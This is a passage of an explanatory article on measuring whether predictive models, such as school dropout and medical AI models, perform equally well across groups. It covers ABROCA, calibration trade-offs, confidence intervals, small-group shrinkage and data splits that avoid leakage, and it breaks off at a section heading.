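Computing a separate AUC for each group requires no cut-off, but each AUC depends only on how the model ranks that group's members against each other. Adding 0.2 to the risk score of every pupil in one school would leave both schools' AUCs unchanged, although it could put that school's pupils at the top of a shared list. Comparing AUCs would not reveal this kind of error in Wisconsin's DEWS, which gave White pupils lower scores than non-White pupils with the same true chance of graduating.

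Two groups can also have the same AUC when the model makes different kinds of mistakes about them. Imagine a northern and a southern school:

- **North.** Half of the future dropouts have higher risk scores than every pupil who will stay. The scores of the other half look just like those of the pupils who will stay.
- **South.** Half of the pupils who will stay have lower scores than every future dropout. The scores of the other half look just like those of the dropouts.

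In both schools, half of the pairs of one dropout and one other pupil are certain to be in the right order and the rest are a coin toss, so the AUC is 0.75. But the model is not equally useful to them:

| False positive rate | True positive rate, North | True positive rate, South |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, with one point for every possible cut-off, and the AUC is the area under it. Here the two schools' curves cross at a false positive rate of one third. The model is far more helpful in the North if staff have time for only a few pupils and need to avoid many false alarms, but it is better in the South if they can help half the school. Subtracting one AUC from the other cancels these differences out.

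Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed a measure that doesn't let them cancel. The absolute between-ROC area, or **ABROCA**, is the area between the two curves, whichever one is on top:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(t) − ROC₂(t)| dt

Here t is the false positive rate, and ROC₁(t) and ROC₂(t) are the two groups' true positive rates at that point. ABROCA is 0.17 for the northern and southern schools, while the difference in AUC is zero. If the two curves never cross, ABROCA equals the absolute difference in AUC.

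Gardner and colleagues used ABROCA to compare how accurately models predicted dropout for men and women in 44 online courses, with gender guessed from students' names. They trained five kinds of model to predict dropout from the first three weeks of a course, and tested them on more than a million students in later runs of the courses. In a business course, one model's ROC curves for men and women crossed at four points. Equalised odds held exactly at those points, so a college that tested the model at only one of them would have found no gap, even though the curves were far apart at many other points.

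A model can have a low ABROCA because it predicts poorly for both groups. The model with the lowest average ABROCA across the 44 courses, 0.018, also had the lowest AUC, 0.56, which is barely better than guessing. When a model is close to guessing for both groups, their ROC curves both lie near the diagonal and so near each other. The most accurate model had an AUC of 0.72 and an ABROCA of 0.028.

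ABROCA compares groups at the same false positive rate, which may require a different cut-off for each group. It is therefore only in a limited sense a comparison across all possible cut-offs, as Gardner and colleagues present it. Adding 0.2 to every score in one group changes neither ABROCA nor the AUC. A school that applies one cut-off to everybody therefore still needs to compare the groups' error rates at that cut-off.

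ABROCA is also biased upwards in small samples. With limited test data, chance makes both curves wobble, and every wobble that separates them adds to the area. With an ordinary difference in AUC, chance is about as likely to favour one group as the other. Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two equally large groups for which the model was equally good, with a true AUC of 0.8 in both. The correct ABROCA was therefore zero, but the typical result was well above it:

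| Test cases | Median ABROCA |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 test cases, 97.5% of the simulated values lay above roughly 0.03, so even a researcher who reported a confidence interval might conclude there was a gap. The problem was worse when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the cases, which is common in dropout prediction. Borchers and Baker add that groups in recent education studies often contain hundreds of students rather than thousands, especially when researchers combine characteristics such as race and gender.

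Dang and colleagues compared poorer pupils with others on 195 separate maths topics. When they shuffled the group labels at random, so that no real gap could remain, the median ABROCA was still 0.018. With the real labels, the median was 0.029 and the worst topic's value was 0.122. Chance could therefore account for most of the gap on a typical topic, but the gap on the worst topic was larger than chance would produce. Studies can also miss a real gap. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) notes that studies reporting fair models have typically not considered whether they had enough data to detect one.

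### Calibration and the conflict between criteria

Developers can also check calibration separately for each group, which would have revealed the problem with DEWS. But a model can be perfectly calibrated in every group without distinguishing between pupils within a group. If 10% of pupils drop out at one school and 30% at another, a model could assign each pupil their school's dropout rate as their risk. With a cut-off of 20%, it would flag nobody at the first school and everybody at the second, giving false positive rates of 0% and 100%.

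A more informative model would do better, but some kind of gap is unavoidable as long as the base rates differ and the model makes mistakes. The reason involves another measure, the **positive predictive value** (PPV), which is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be positive. A school that wants "high risk" to mean the same thing for all its pupils would want equal PPVs across groups.

Take a group of N pupils with a base rate of p. It has p × N future dropouts, and the model correctly flags TPR × p × N of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N pupils who will stay gives the false positive rate:

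FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Now suppose that a model has a PPV of 0.7 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in two schools with 1,000 pupils each:

| | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Future dropouts | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 240 |
| False alarms | 34 | 103 |
| Pupils who will stay | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 3.8% | 14.7% |

A pupil who will stay is almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the second school as in the first. The developers could equalise the false positive rates, but then either the model would catch a different share of the dropouts in each school or its flags would be less reliable in one school than in the other.

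Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true of the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's data. In that sample, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and equal true positive rates, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders as high-risk, which widened the gap.

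*Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes a related result by Kleinberg and colleagues. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly, scores that are calibrated within each group can't also have the same average in both groups, both for people who have the outcome and for people who don't. As *The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017) points out, a model that never makes a mistake satisfies all of these criteria whatever the base rates are.

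The conflict is small when the base rates are similar. With base rates of 28% and 30% instead of 10% and 30%, the false positive rates in the example would be 13.3% and 14.7%. If a model has a PPV of 0.7 and finds 80% of the dropouts in one of these schools, but has a false positive rate of 25% in the other, the difference in base rates can't be the main reason for the gap. The equation is therefore useful for judging how much of a gap is unavoidable, as well as for proving that some gap is.

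Which criterion should take priority depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Chouldechova is mainly concerned with defendants who get harsher penalties, for whom false positives are the obvious harm, but she notes that some justice systems use risk scores to decide who gets support. Schools usually use flags more like this. If a flag brings tutoring, a group with a low true positive rate misses out on help. If it mainly brings stigma, as some Wisconsin pupils complained, the false positive rate matters more.

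### Numerical outcomes

Some models predict a number, such as a test score, so there are no true or false positives to count. Two common measures are the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and the true score, and R², which compares the model's squared errors with how much the true scores vary:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the true scores)

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone. The formula uses the variance within whichever group the developers are looking at, so the same errors give a lower R² in a group whose scores are closer together.

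Rahman, Orka and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Graph Learning of Wearable Actigraphy and Sleep Traces*, show how much this can matter. They used 21 days of Fitbit data, together with facts such as age, household income and parents' education, to predict how 6,091 American adolescents scored on a test of language and reading skills. Their results by parental education were:

| | All | 12 years or less | 13–16 years | 17 years or more |
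|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 6,091 | 280 | 1,896 | 3,905 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 6.94 | 6.15 | 6.54 | 6.42 |
| Mean absolute error | 4.62 | 4.76 | 4.56 | 4.63 |
| R² | 0.279 | 0.029 | 0.214 | 0.146 |
| Average prediction minus true score | −0.19 | +0.95 | −0.13 | −0.31 |

The model's mean absolute error is about the same for all groups, but its R² suggests that it fails almost completely for adolescents whose parents have the least education. Most of the drop in R² occurs because this group's scores vary less than those of the whole sample. If they had varied as much, the same errors would have given an R² of about 0.24.

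R² is lower in all three groups than in the whole sample. Adolescents with more educated parents score higher on average, and the model's inputs include the parents' education, so it can explain much of the variation between the groups. That input is far less useful for telling apart two adolescents in the same group.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that absolute error and average bias should be the main measures of whether a model works equally well for everyone. These measures are reasonable for judging how far off a typical prediction is, but the low R² is also informative. If the scores follow a bell curve, predicting the group's average for each of the 280 adolescents would give a mean absolute error of about 4.9, hardly worse than the model's 4.76. For the whole sample, the same approach would give about 5.5, compared with the model's 4.62. A school trying to identify which children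 of less educated parents need help with reading would therefore gain little from this model.

The mean absolute error also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low. The model overestimated this group's scores by almost one point on average, so a school that offered help to everyone below a certain predicted score would overlook more of these adolescents. Reporting each group's average error and standard deviation alongside its mean absolute error and R² shows all of this.

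### How often studies report results by group

Most studies of medical AI don't report any measure by group. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review published in June, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) looked for results by sex, age, and race or ethnicity in 545 studies of commercial radiology products. Only 77 studies gave both demographic details and results for demographic groups, a figure Osaka Metropolitan University repeated in its September press release, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026). Another six gave results by group without saying how many patients were in each. Only 392 studies described their patients' demographics, though the press release gives the impression that all 545 did.

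The 77 studies are 14% of the total. Only eight studies gave both patient numbers and results by race or ethnicity. Walston and colleagues found no clear sign that newer studies were more likely to report results by group, and no clear difference between manufacturer-sponsored studies and others.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* also found that none of the approved Japanese products it examined came with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three of them (15%) gave results by scanner manufacturer, and one of these found 65% of lung nodules on one manufacturer's machines and 69% on another's. Many studies don't even describe who was in the data. Of the 268 studies in *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, 122 reported patients' sex and 96 reported their race, ethnicity or ancestry.

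In education, missing records can make the gap between groups hard to measure. Dang and colleagues had no information on family poverty for 71% of the pupils on Eedi, so their comparison of poorer pupils with others covers only the remaining 29%.

When a study gives only an overall result, readers can still work out how bad the result for one group could be. Walston and colleagues do this by assuming that all the mistakes fall on that group:

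lowest possible result = 1 − (1 − overall result) / group's share

Studies of one widely tested chest X-ray product reported an average sensitivity of 84%, and on average 47% of their patients were women. The product could therefore have a sensitivity of only 66% for women, if it detected every case in men. Strictly, this calculation should use women's share of the patients who have the disease, which many studies don't report. If a group makes up 14% of the patients, the product could miss every case in that group and still have an overall sensitivity of 84%.

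## How can a real gap be told from chance?

Developers test a model on a sample of pupils, and a different sample would have given slightly different results. Two groups can therefore show a gap even when the model is equally accurate for both. If the true accuracy in a group is a and the test set includes n of its members, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy, is:

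standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

The measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. At 85% accuracy, this margin is 11 percentage points for a school with 40 test pupils and 2 points for one with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many pupils.

For a true positive rate, n is the number of actual positives. If 10% of the 40 pupils drop out, the rate depends on only four pupils, and each of them changes it by 25 percentage points.

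### Comparing many small groups

Suppose that a test set has 800 pupils and that the model has an 85% chance of being right about each of them. Developers could sort these pupils in several ways:

| Sorted by | Pupils per group | 95% margin for each group | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 400 | 3.5 points | 2 points |
| Grade (4 groups) | 200 | 5 points | 5 points |
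| School (20 groups) | 40 | 11 points | 21 points |

The model serves the 20 schools equally well, so all of these gaps are due to chance. Its measured accuracy will typically be about 95% at the best school and about 74% at the worst, partly because the schools are small and partly because the best and worst of 20 results are further apart than two results picked at random.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this affects all six summary measures they examined, including the difference and the ratio between the best and worst groups. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups, and every measure was too high on average. Worst-group accuracy tends to be too low for the same reason. A developer who compares the gap between schools with the gap between genders may therefore conclude that school matters more, simply because there are more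 schools.

For one measure, the variance of the groups' results, the correction is simple:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

If the 20 schools' accuracies have a standard deviation of 7 points, their variance is 49. The squared standard error for 40 pupils is about 32. Subtracting that from 49 leaves about 17, so the true accuracies have a standard deviation of only about 4 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

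Developers often use the bootstrap to put an interval around this figure. They draw a new sample of the same size from their test cases, with replacement, recompute the figure, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. But the original test cases already contain chance variation, and redrawing them adds about as much again, so the correction has to be roughly twice as large. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, the usual bootstrap interval never included the true variance of zero, even with the single correction. With the double correction, the interval included zero more than 99% of the time.

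Lum and colleagues then tested an income model on census data. The ordinary intervals suggested that its true positive rate varied by race and by age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so chance could explain the variation.

### An interval for the gap itself

Developers often check whether two groups' separate confidence intervals overlap, which can miss a real gap. Suppose a model is 87% accurate in one school and 83% accurate in another, with 1,000 test pupils in each. The 95% confidence intervals are 84.9% to 89.1% and 80.7% to 85.3%, which overlap. But the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here 1.6 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points and excludes zero.

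*Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) recommends Newcombe's method for gaps in proportions, such as accuracy or error rates. The method calculates a confidence interval for each group, using a formula that also works in small samples, and combines the two into an interval for the gap. In the first example, where accuracy was 92% in School A and 60% in School D, the interval runs from 14 to 53 percentage points. The model almost certainly does worse in School D, but with only 20 pupils there, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

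Choi and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for AUC. They illustrate both methods with a model that predicts which of 3,630 students will graduate. Among students who dropped out, it wrongly predicted graduation for 68% of the women and 62% of the men, and the interval for this gap runs from −3 to 15 points. The AUC was 0.03 higher for women, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.069. This interval is probably too narrow, because they drew bootstrap samples of 3,630 students although only about 1,090 were in the test set.

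The bootstrap can't make up for a very small group, because it only redraws the same few people. The software package *meval* (2025) switches to a version of Newcombe's method for AUC when a group has 50 or fewer cases, because the standard intervals are unreliable at that size.

None of these intervals allows for the number of comparisons. If developers check each of 20 equally well-served schools against the true average, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significantly different at the usual 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 schools of 40 pupils each, it widens each school's margin from 11 to 17 points. This prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect.

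### Shuffling the group labels

ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, needs a different test because chance alone pushes it above zero. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Conrad Borchers found that simulated ABROCA values followed none of the standard statistical distributions he tried. He proposes a randomisation test instead:

1. Compute ABROCA for the real groups.
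2. Shuffle the group labels among the test cases and compute it again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled value exceeds the real one. That share is the p-value, and a value below 5% is the usual standard for a significant gap.

Borchers then measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a real gap. He simulated true AUC differences of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 with test sets of 100 to 2,000 cases. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. Reaching this for a difference of 0.10 took about 1,000 cases, split evenly between the groups. Even 2,000 cases were too few for a difference of 0.05, or for a difference of 0.10 when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the cases.

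These data are simulated, and real records could be messier. The result is still worrying for education research because, according to Borchers, test sets in higher education studies rarely exceed 2,000 students.

Shuffling can also mislead when base rates differ between groups. Suppose that five of the 100 pupils in a small group drop out, compared with 30% of all pupils. Each shuffled version of the group will contain about 30 dropouts, so its ROC curve will vary less by chance than the real group's, and the test may report a gap that is only this extra variation. Shuffling group labels separately among the dropouts and the other pupils avoids this.

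Developers can test the 20 schools the same way, by repeatedly reassigning pupils to schools at random and recording the gap between the best and worst school each time. In the example, this gap would exceed roughly 28 points only 5% of the time, so an observed gap of 21 points would be no evidence of a problem.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equality

A test with low power will usually find no gap, whether or not one exists. Choi and colleagues give the example of Zambrano and colleagues (2024), who concluded that their models of student learning were not particularly biased against any group because the AUCs differed by at most 0.033. Their data included 831 White students but only 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students. In Choi and colleagues' simulations, a group of 10 could have an AUC 0.34 below everyone else's, or 0.12 above it, even when the model was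 equally good for both.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, evaluated a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. They found no detectable variation between groups in the share of returning patients the model missed. Since the intervals were very wide, they concluded that the sample was too small to show whether that share differed between groups.

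To show that a model serves two groups about equally well, developers first have to decide how large a gap they could tolerate. They then check whether the whole interval around the measured gap lies within that limit. Suppose the limit is 5 points and the measured gap is 1 point. With 1,000 pupils in each school, the interval runs from about −2 to 4 points, which is good evidence of near equality. With 40 pupils in each, it runs from about −15 to 17, so there could still be a serious gap in either direction. Statistical methods can't determine the limit, and Borchers leaves it to practitioners and policymakers because it depends on what happens to students whom the model gets wrong.

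### Resampling schools instead of pupils

The formula for the standard error assumes that each pupil provides independent evidence. Pupils at the same school share teachers, a neighbourhood and the person who records absences, so the model's mistakes about them tend to go together. With m pupils per school and a correlation of ρ between the results of pupils in the same school, the squared standard error grows by a factor of:

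1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 25 schools with 40 pupils each and a correlation of just 0.05, the factor is 2.95. The 1,000 pupils then give about as much information as 340 independent ones, and the margin of error at 85% accuracy rises from 2.2 to 3.8 percentage points.

The bootstrap can account for similarities among pupils at the same school if developers draw whole schools. They pick 25 schools at random with replacement, include all the pupils from each, compute the gap, and repeat. Drawing whole schools matters most when comparing kinds of school, such as rural and urban ones. In a comparison of boys and girls, much of the effect of this similarity cancels out, because most schools have both. The method is unreliable with only a handful of schools.

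*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) suggests mixed-effects models for data of this kind. These estimate the differences between groups while allowing each school, or each speaker in a set of recordings, to have its own typical level. This can be necessary for data like the speech recordings Herlihy and colleagues used, in which 4,282 audio clips come from only 105 people.

### Pulling small groups toward the mean

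So far, each group's accuracy has been estimated from its own members alone. A hierarchical estimate also uses the other groups, on the assumption that an extreme result in a small group is probably partly luck. One version, known as empirical Bayes, is:

estimate = mean + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (group's result − mean)

Here σ is the group's standard error and τ² is the variance of the groups' true accuracies, which developers can estimate with a correction like the one above. For example, τ² might be 17, as before, with a mean accuracy of 85% and an accuracy of 70% on one school's test pupils. If the school has 40 test pupils, σ² is 32, so the fraction is about 0.35 and the estimate is 80%. If it has 1,000, σ² is 1.3, the fraction is 0.93 and the estimate is 71%.

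Herlihy and colleagues tested several such methods on the diabetes data. They treated the full set of 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 to see how close each method came. Hierarchical estimates were considerably more accurate than separate ones, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

Their own method, structured regression, pulls each group's estimate toward those of similar groups as well as toward the overall mean. It predicts each group's result from characteristics such as age, sex, race and medical history, and adds a separate term for the group itself. A penalty keeps these terms small unless the data strongly support larger ones. With no penalty, the method returns the separate estimates, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same estimate. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and about as reliable.

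These estimates are closer to the truth on average, but not for every group. If the model is only 70% accurate in the school with 40 pupils, an estimate of 80% understates a serious failure. Developers should therefore publish the original result and the number of pupils alongside each estimate.

### Intersecting groups

A model can work well for girls overall and for pupils at School D overall but badly for girls at School D. Groups shrink quickly when characteristics are combined. In Herlihy and colleagues' samples of 5,000 patients, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only six were Hispanic women over 80. Combining race, age and sex produced 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 members.

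Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate when a group is too small for any test to show a difference. They mainly study how often a model makes favourable decisions about each group, rather than its accuracy. If a model rejects 90% of the population, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members before there is significant evidence that the model disadvantages them. By a similar calculation for accuracy, a model that is right about 85% of all pupils would have to be wrong about at least five members of a group of 10 before the difference was significant.

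Many audits use a fixed threshold, such as a gap of 10 points. On criminal justice and census data, Ferrara and colleagues found that such a threshold flagged small groups whose gaps could be due to chance and missed smaller but statistically clear gaps in large groups. They recommend a standard significance test for large groups and a Bayesian test for small ones. The Bayesian test combines the data with a starting assumption to give a range of plausible gaps.

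Another proposal is to multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population. This gives less weight to noisy results from small groups, but also to real failures in those groups, much as overall accuracy does. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the general dilemma. A measure that combines the raw results of many tiny groups is meaningless, while one that demands less fairness for small groups so that the measure can be estimated is morally inadequate.

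*meval* helps developers decide which combinations to look at first by ranking groups on both the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence, then displaying those with the best combined rank. Because this picks out extreme results, developers should confirm them on new data.

### How many test cases are enough?

The answer depends on the gap that developers want to be able to detect. If a model is 85% accurate in one group, these are the approximate numbers needed for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference:

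| Accuracy in the other group | Test cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% | 900 |
| 75% | 250 |
| 65% | 70 |

Detecting a gap in true positive rates takes far more pupils. Telling a rate of 60% from one of 50% takes nearly 400 future dropouts in each group, or almost 4,000 pupils per group if 10% drop out. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to measure the gap itself, counting a difference in error rates as larger when a test would need fewer cases to detect it.

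Many test sets fall well short of these numbers. In *NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data*, Islam, Park and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,444 people, including 46 Black and 45 Asian participants, for home recordings to help assess Parkinson's disease. Their test sets had 100 to 121 recordings, and a random sample of 100 would include about three from Black participants.

An early rule of thumb in education was to have at least 100 students from each group in both the training and the test set. In *Extending Machine Learning to Predict Unbalanced Physics Course Outcomes*, DeVore, Yang and Stewart (2020) adopted it as an ideal when they predicted the grades of 7,184 physics students. Their model's overall performance had stopped improving much once the training data included about 100 students with the rarer outcome, and they thought the same number probably applied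 to demographic groups. Their own data fell short because only 62 students from underrepresented minorities and 90 first-generation students had received a D or an F, so they split the data in half to keep some of these students in both the training and the test set.

With 100 test students, the margin of error at 85% accuracy is 7 points, so a large gap can be detected but a moderate one can't. DeVore and colleagues decided not to recommend a general minimum sample size because the right number depends on how precise the answer has to be.

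They also made their results look more precise than they were. They repeated the analysis on 200 random samples of the same students and divided the spread of the results by √200 to judge whether differences were significant. By that method, drawing more samples could make a tiny difference significant without adding any new students. Their model identified 39% of the women who got a D or an F, compared with 46% of all students who got those grades. The data included only 120 of these women, so the margin of error on the 39% is about 9 points, and chance could explain the difference. A second model, which predicted grades of C or below, identified 61% of the women with those grades and 69% of all students with them. That difference is more convincing because it is based on 414 women.

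## How should data be split to test a model on new schools, groups or days?

Even a large test set can mislead if its pupils are too much like those in the training data. Developers often split their data at random, so pupils from the same school, and repeated answers from the same pupil, end up in both the training and test sets. A model can then do well on the test by recognising the school or the pupil, which won't help it at a new school.

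### How a random split flatters a model

Suppose a survey covers ten schools. In five of them 80% of pupils pass a maths test, and in the other five 20% do. The survey contains nothing useful about individual pupils, but it includes the size of their school, which is different for all ten. If the pupils are split at random into training and test sets, a model can learn the more common result for each school size and be right for 80% of the test pupils. Now suppose the model is used on an eleventh school, whose size isn't in the training data. If that school is equally likely to be of either kind, the model will on average be right for half its pupils.

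Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test cases that they would not contain in real use. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four people and a model that detects Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. With ten recordings of each person and a random split, the training data include recordings of each test person walking at exactly the same speed, so the model is always right. If the developers instead leave all of one person's recordings out of training and test the model on them, accuracy drops to roughly 50%.

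Saeb and colleagues found the same problem in real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. When they split the 10,299 recordings at random, the model misclassified about 2% of them, even with data from only two people. When they split the recordings by person, it misclassified 27% with two people and 7% to 9% with all 30.

They then reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to make medical predictions, and found that 28 had split their data by recording. The median error was 5.6% in those studies and 13.0% in those that split by person. The studies had different tasks, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

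Splitting by person can expose a model that recognises people but can't repair it, as Max Little objects in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. It also misses other shortcuts, so if all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model that detects age will still look good. Little adds that splitting by person can make a model look too weak, because leaving someone out may remove a pattern that nobody else in the training data shows. But new patients can also have patterns missing from the training data, so a test for new patients should include that difficulty. In simulations by Saeb and colleagues, splitting by person came much closer to the true error for new people.

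Leakage can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose the data come from 18 urban schools and two rural ones. A random split of pupils puts some from both rural schools in the training data, so the model may look equally accurate for rural and urban pupils. If the developers instead hold out a whole rural school, the model has only one rural school to learn from, and its accuracy may fall much further than if they held out an urban school.

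### Which split to use

Imagine that 1,200 pupils in 12 schools answer a short questionnaire on each of five days during a year. Developers could split the 6,000 answers in several ways:

| Split | Test set | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A fifth of all answers | Accuracy for more answers from the same pupils on the same days |
| Stratified by group | A fifth of the answers from each gender and school | The same, with enough test answers from each group |
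| Whole pupils | All answers from a fifth of the pupils | Accuracy for new pupils at the same schools |
| One school at a time | All answers from one school, repeated for each school | Accuracy at a new school on the same days |
| One day at a time | All answers from one day, repeated for each day | Accuracy for the same pupils on another day that year |
| Later days | The last day's answers, with training on earlier days only | Accuracy for the same pupils in the near future |
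| Later years | Answers from next year's new pupils | Accuracy for future pupils at the same schools |

Developers can also combine these splits, for example by training on the first four days at 11 schools and testing on the last day at the twelfth.

Stratifying a split keeps each group's share about the same in the training and test sets, while grouping keeps related cases, such as all the pupils from one school, in the same set. If developers can't do both perfectly, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend keeping related cases together, even if the shares become uneven.

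The right split depends on how the model will be used. If a district will use it only in the 12 schools it was trained on, leaving out whole schools makes the test too hard. If a school wants to predict how its current pupils will do next term, the model should learn from those pupils' past answers. A random split would be wrong here because the model could use a pupil's later answers to predict earlier ones.

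Splitting data by gender is usually less useful than splitting by school, because a model will be used at new schools but not on new genders. Leaving all girls out of the training data would show how well a model trained only on boys works for girls, which schools rarely need to know. It makes more sense to train on both boys and girls, leave out whole schools, and compare the model's accuracy for boys and girls at those schools.

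Recent education studies differ in whether they split data by student. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) keeps all of a student's answers on one side of the split. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) splits by enrolment, and its 32,593 enrolments come from 28,785 students, so a student who enrolled twice can be in both the training and the test set. At most 13% of the students had more than one enrolment, so the effect may be small.

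Holding out whole schools matters most when a model uses facts about the school, because those facts can identify the school. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Calculus Gradient*, held out whole high schools when testing whether local child poverty and the high school's course enrolment improved predictions for students at a university in San Antonio.

The number of schools also limits how much a test can show. As Baygin and colleagues point out, ten thousand images from three hospitals provide only three tests of how a model works at a new hospital. With 12 schools, developers should publish all 12 results, not just the average. *Machine Learning Analysis of Heterogeneity in the Effect of Student Mindset Interventions* (2018) had 76 schools and put about a fifth of them in the test set. It tried many random splits and chose the one that made the training and test schools most alike. This makes the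 result depend less on luck, but a new school might differ more from the training schools than the test schools do.

### An early framework for education

Chejara, Prieto and colleagues (2021), in *EFAR-MMLA*, proposed a standard set of tests for multimodal learning analytics, which uses data such as sound, video and computer logs to study learning. They distinguish three levels:

- **Instance.** The model predicts new cases from the same students and situation.
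- **Group.** The model predicts for a group of students that was not in the training data.
- **Context.** The model predicts in a different setting, such as another classroom or activity.

Of 13 earlier studies that they classified, ten had tested only the first level.

The framework was tried on ten students in an upper-secondary biology class, who worked in small groups in two sessions. The models used the students' speech and writing to estimate how well each group was collaborating in each half-minute. Human raters scored collaboration from −14 to 14. Always guessing 0 gave a typical error of 7.0 points, and two human raters differed by about 2.1 points.

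The models that used speaking time, writing activity and word counts beat the constant guess on average at all three levels. But their results were stable only at the first level and varied widely for new groups and contexts. One group talked and typed a lot, mostly off topic. The raters gave it low scores, but the models couldn't detect that it was off topic.

This study is very small, with 325 half-minutes of data. The same class took part in both sessions, so the context test didn't involve new students. The topic and the make-up of the groups also changed between sessions, so it is unclear which change made the predictions less reliable.

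### Survey days

School surveys have the same problem when everything changes from one day to the next. Answers can differ between days for at least three reasons:

- **Who attends.** A Friday catch-up session, for example, will include more of the pupils who are often absent.
- **What happened that day.** An exam, a heatwave or a fight at lunch can affect how pupils answer.
- **How staff ran the survey.** One teacher may explain the questions and another may not. The room, the device and the time allowed can also differ.

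If researchers visit each school on a different day, they can't separate the effect of the day from the effect of the school. Suppose a model is 86% accurate at School A, surveyed on Monday, and 76% accurate at School B, surveyed on Tuesday. The whole 10-point gap could be due to the schools or to the days. The model could even be better suited to School B, if something about Tuesday lowered its accuracy by more than the school raised it.

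To find out, the researchers could survey a random half of each school's pupils on each day:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| School A | 86% | 80% |
| School B | 82% | 76% |

Accuracy is 4 points higher at School A on both days, and 6 points higher on Monday at both schools. The school therefore accounts for 4 points of the original gap and the day for 6. Real differences would be less consistent, and small ones could be due to chance.

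Not every school has to take part every day. If School A takes part on Monday and Tuesday, School B on Tuesday and Wednesday, and so on, researchers can use the shared days to compare the schools. This works as long as a day has roughly the same effect at every school. Researchers should record events that affect only one school, such as a fire alarm.

Random assignment also matters, because otherwise a difference between days may just reflect who attended. Researchers should record which answers come from a catch-up session and compare pupils with similar attendance.

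If the data have already been collected, with each school on a different day, developers can still leave out one school at a time for testing. This estimates accuracy at a new school on a new day, which is often what they want to know, but they can't tell why accuracy is lower at one school than at another.

If the same pupils answer on several days, holding out one day still leaves their answers from other days in the training data. To estimate accuracy for new pupils on a new day, developers have to hold out both the day and the pupils. They should also be careful about using the date as a feature, since the model will have to predict for dates it has never seen. Removing the date may not be enough, because the answers can reveal it, as in the study of reading-related skills described earlier.

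### Testing on later years

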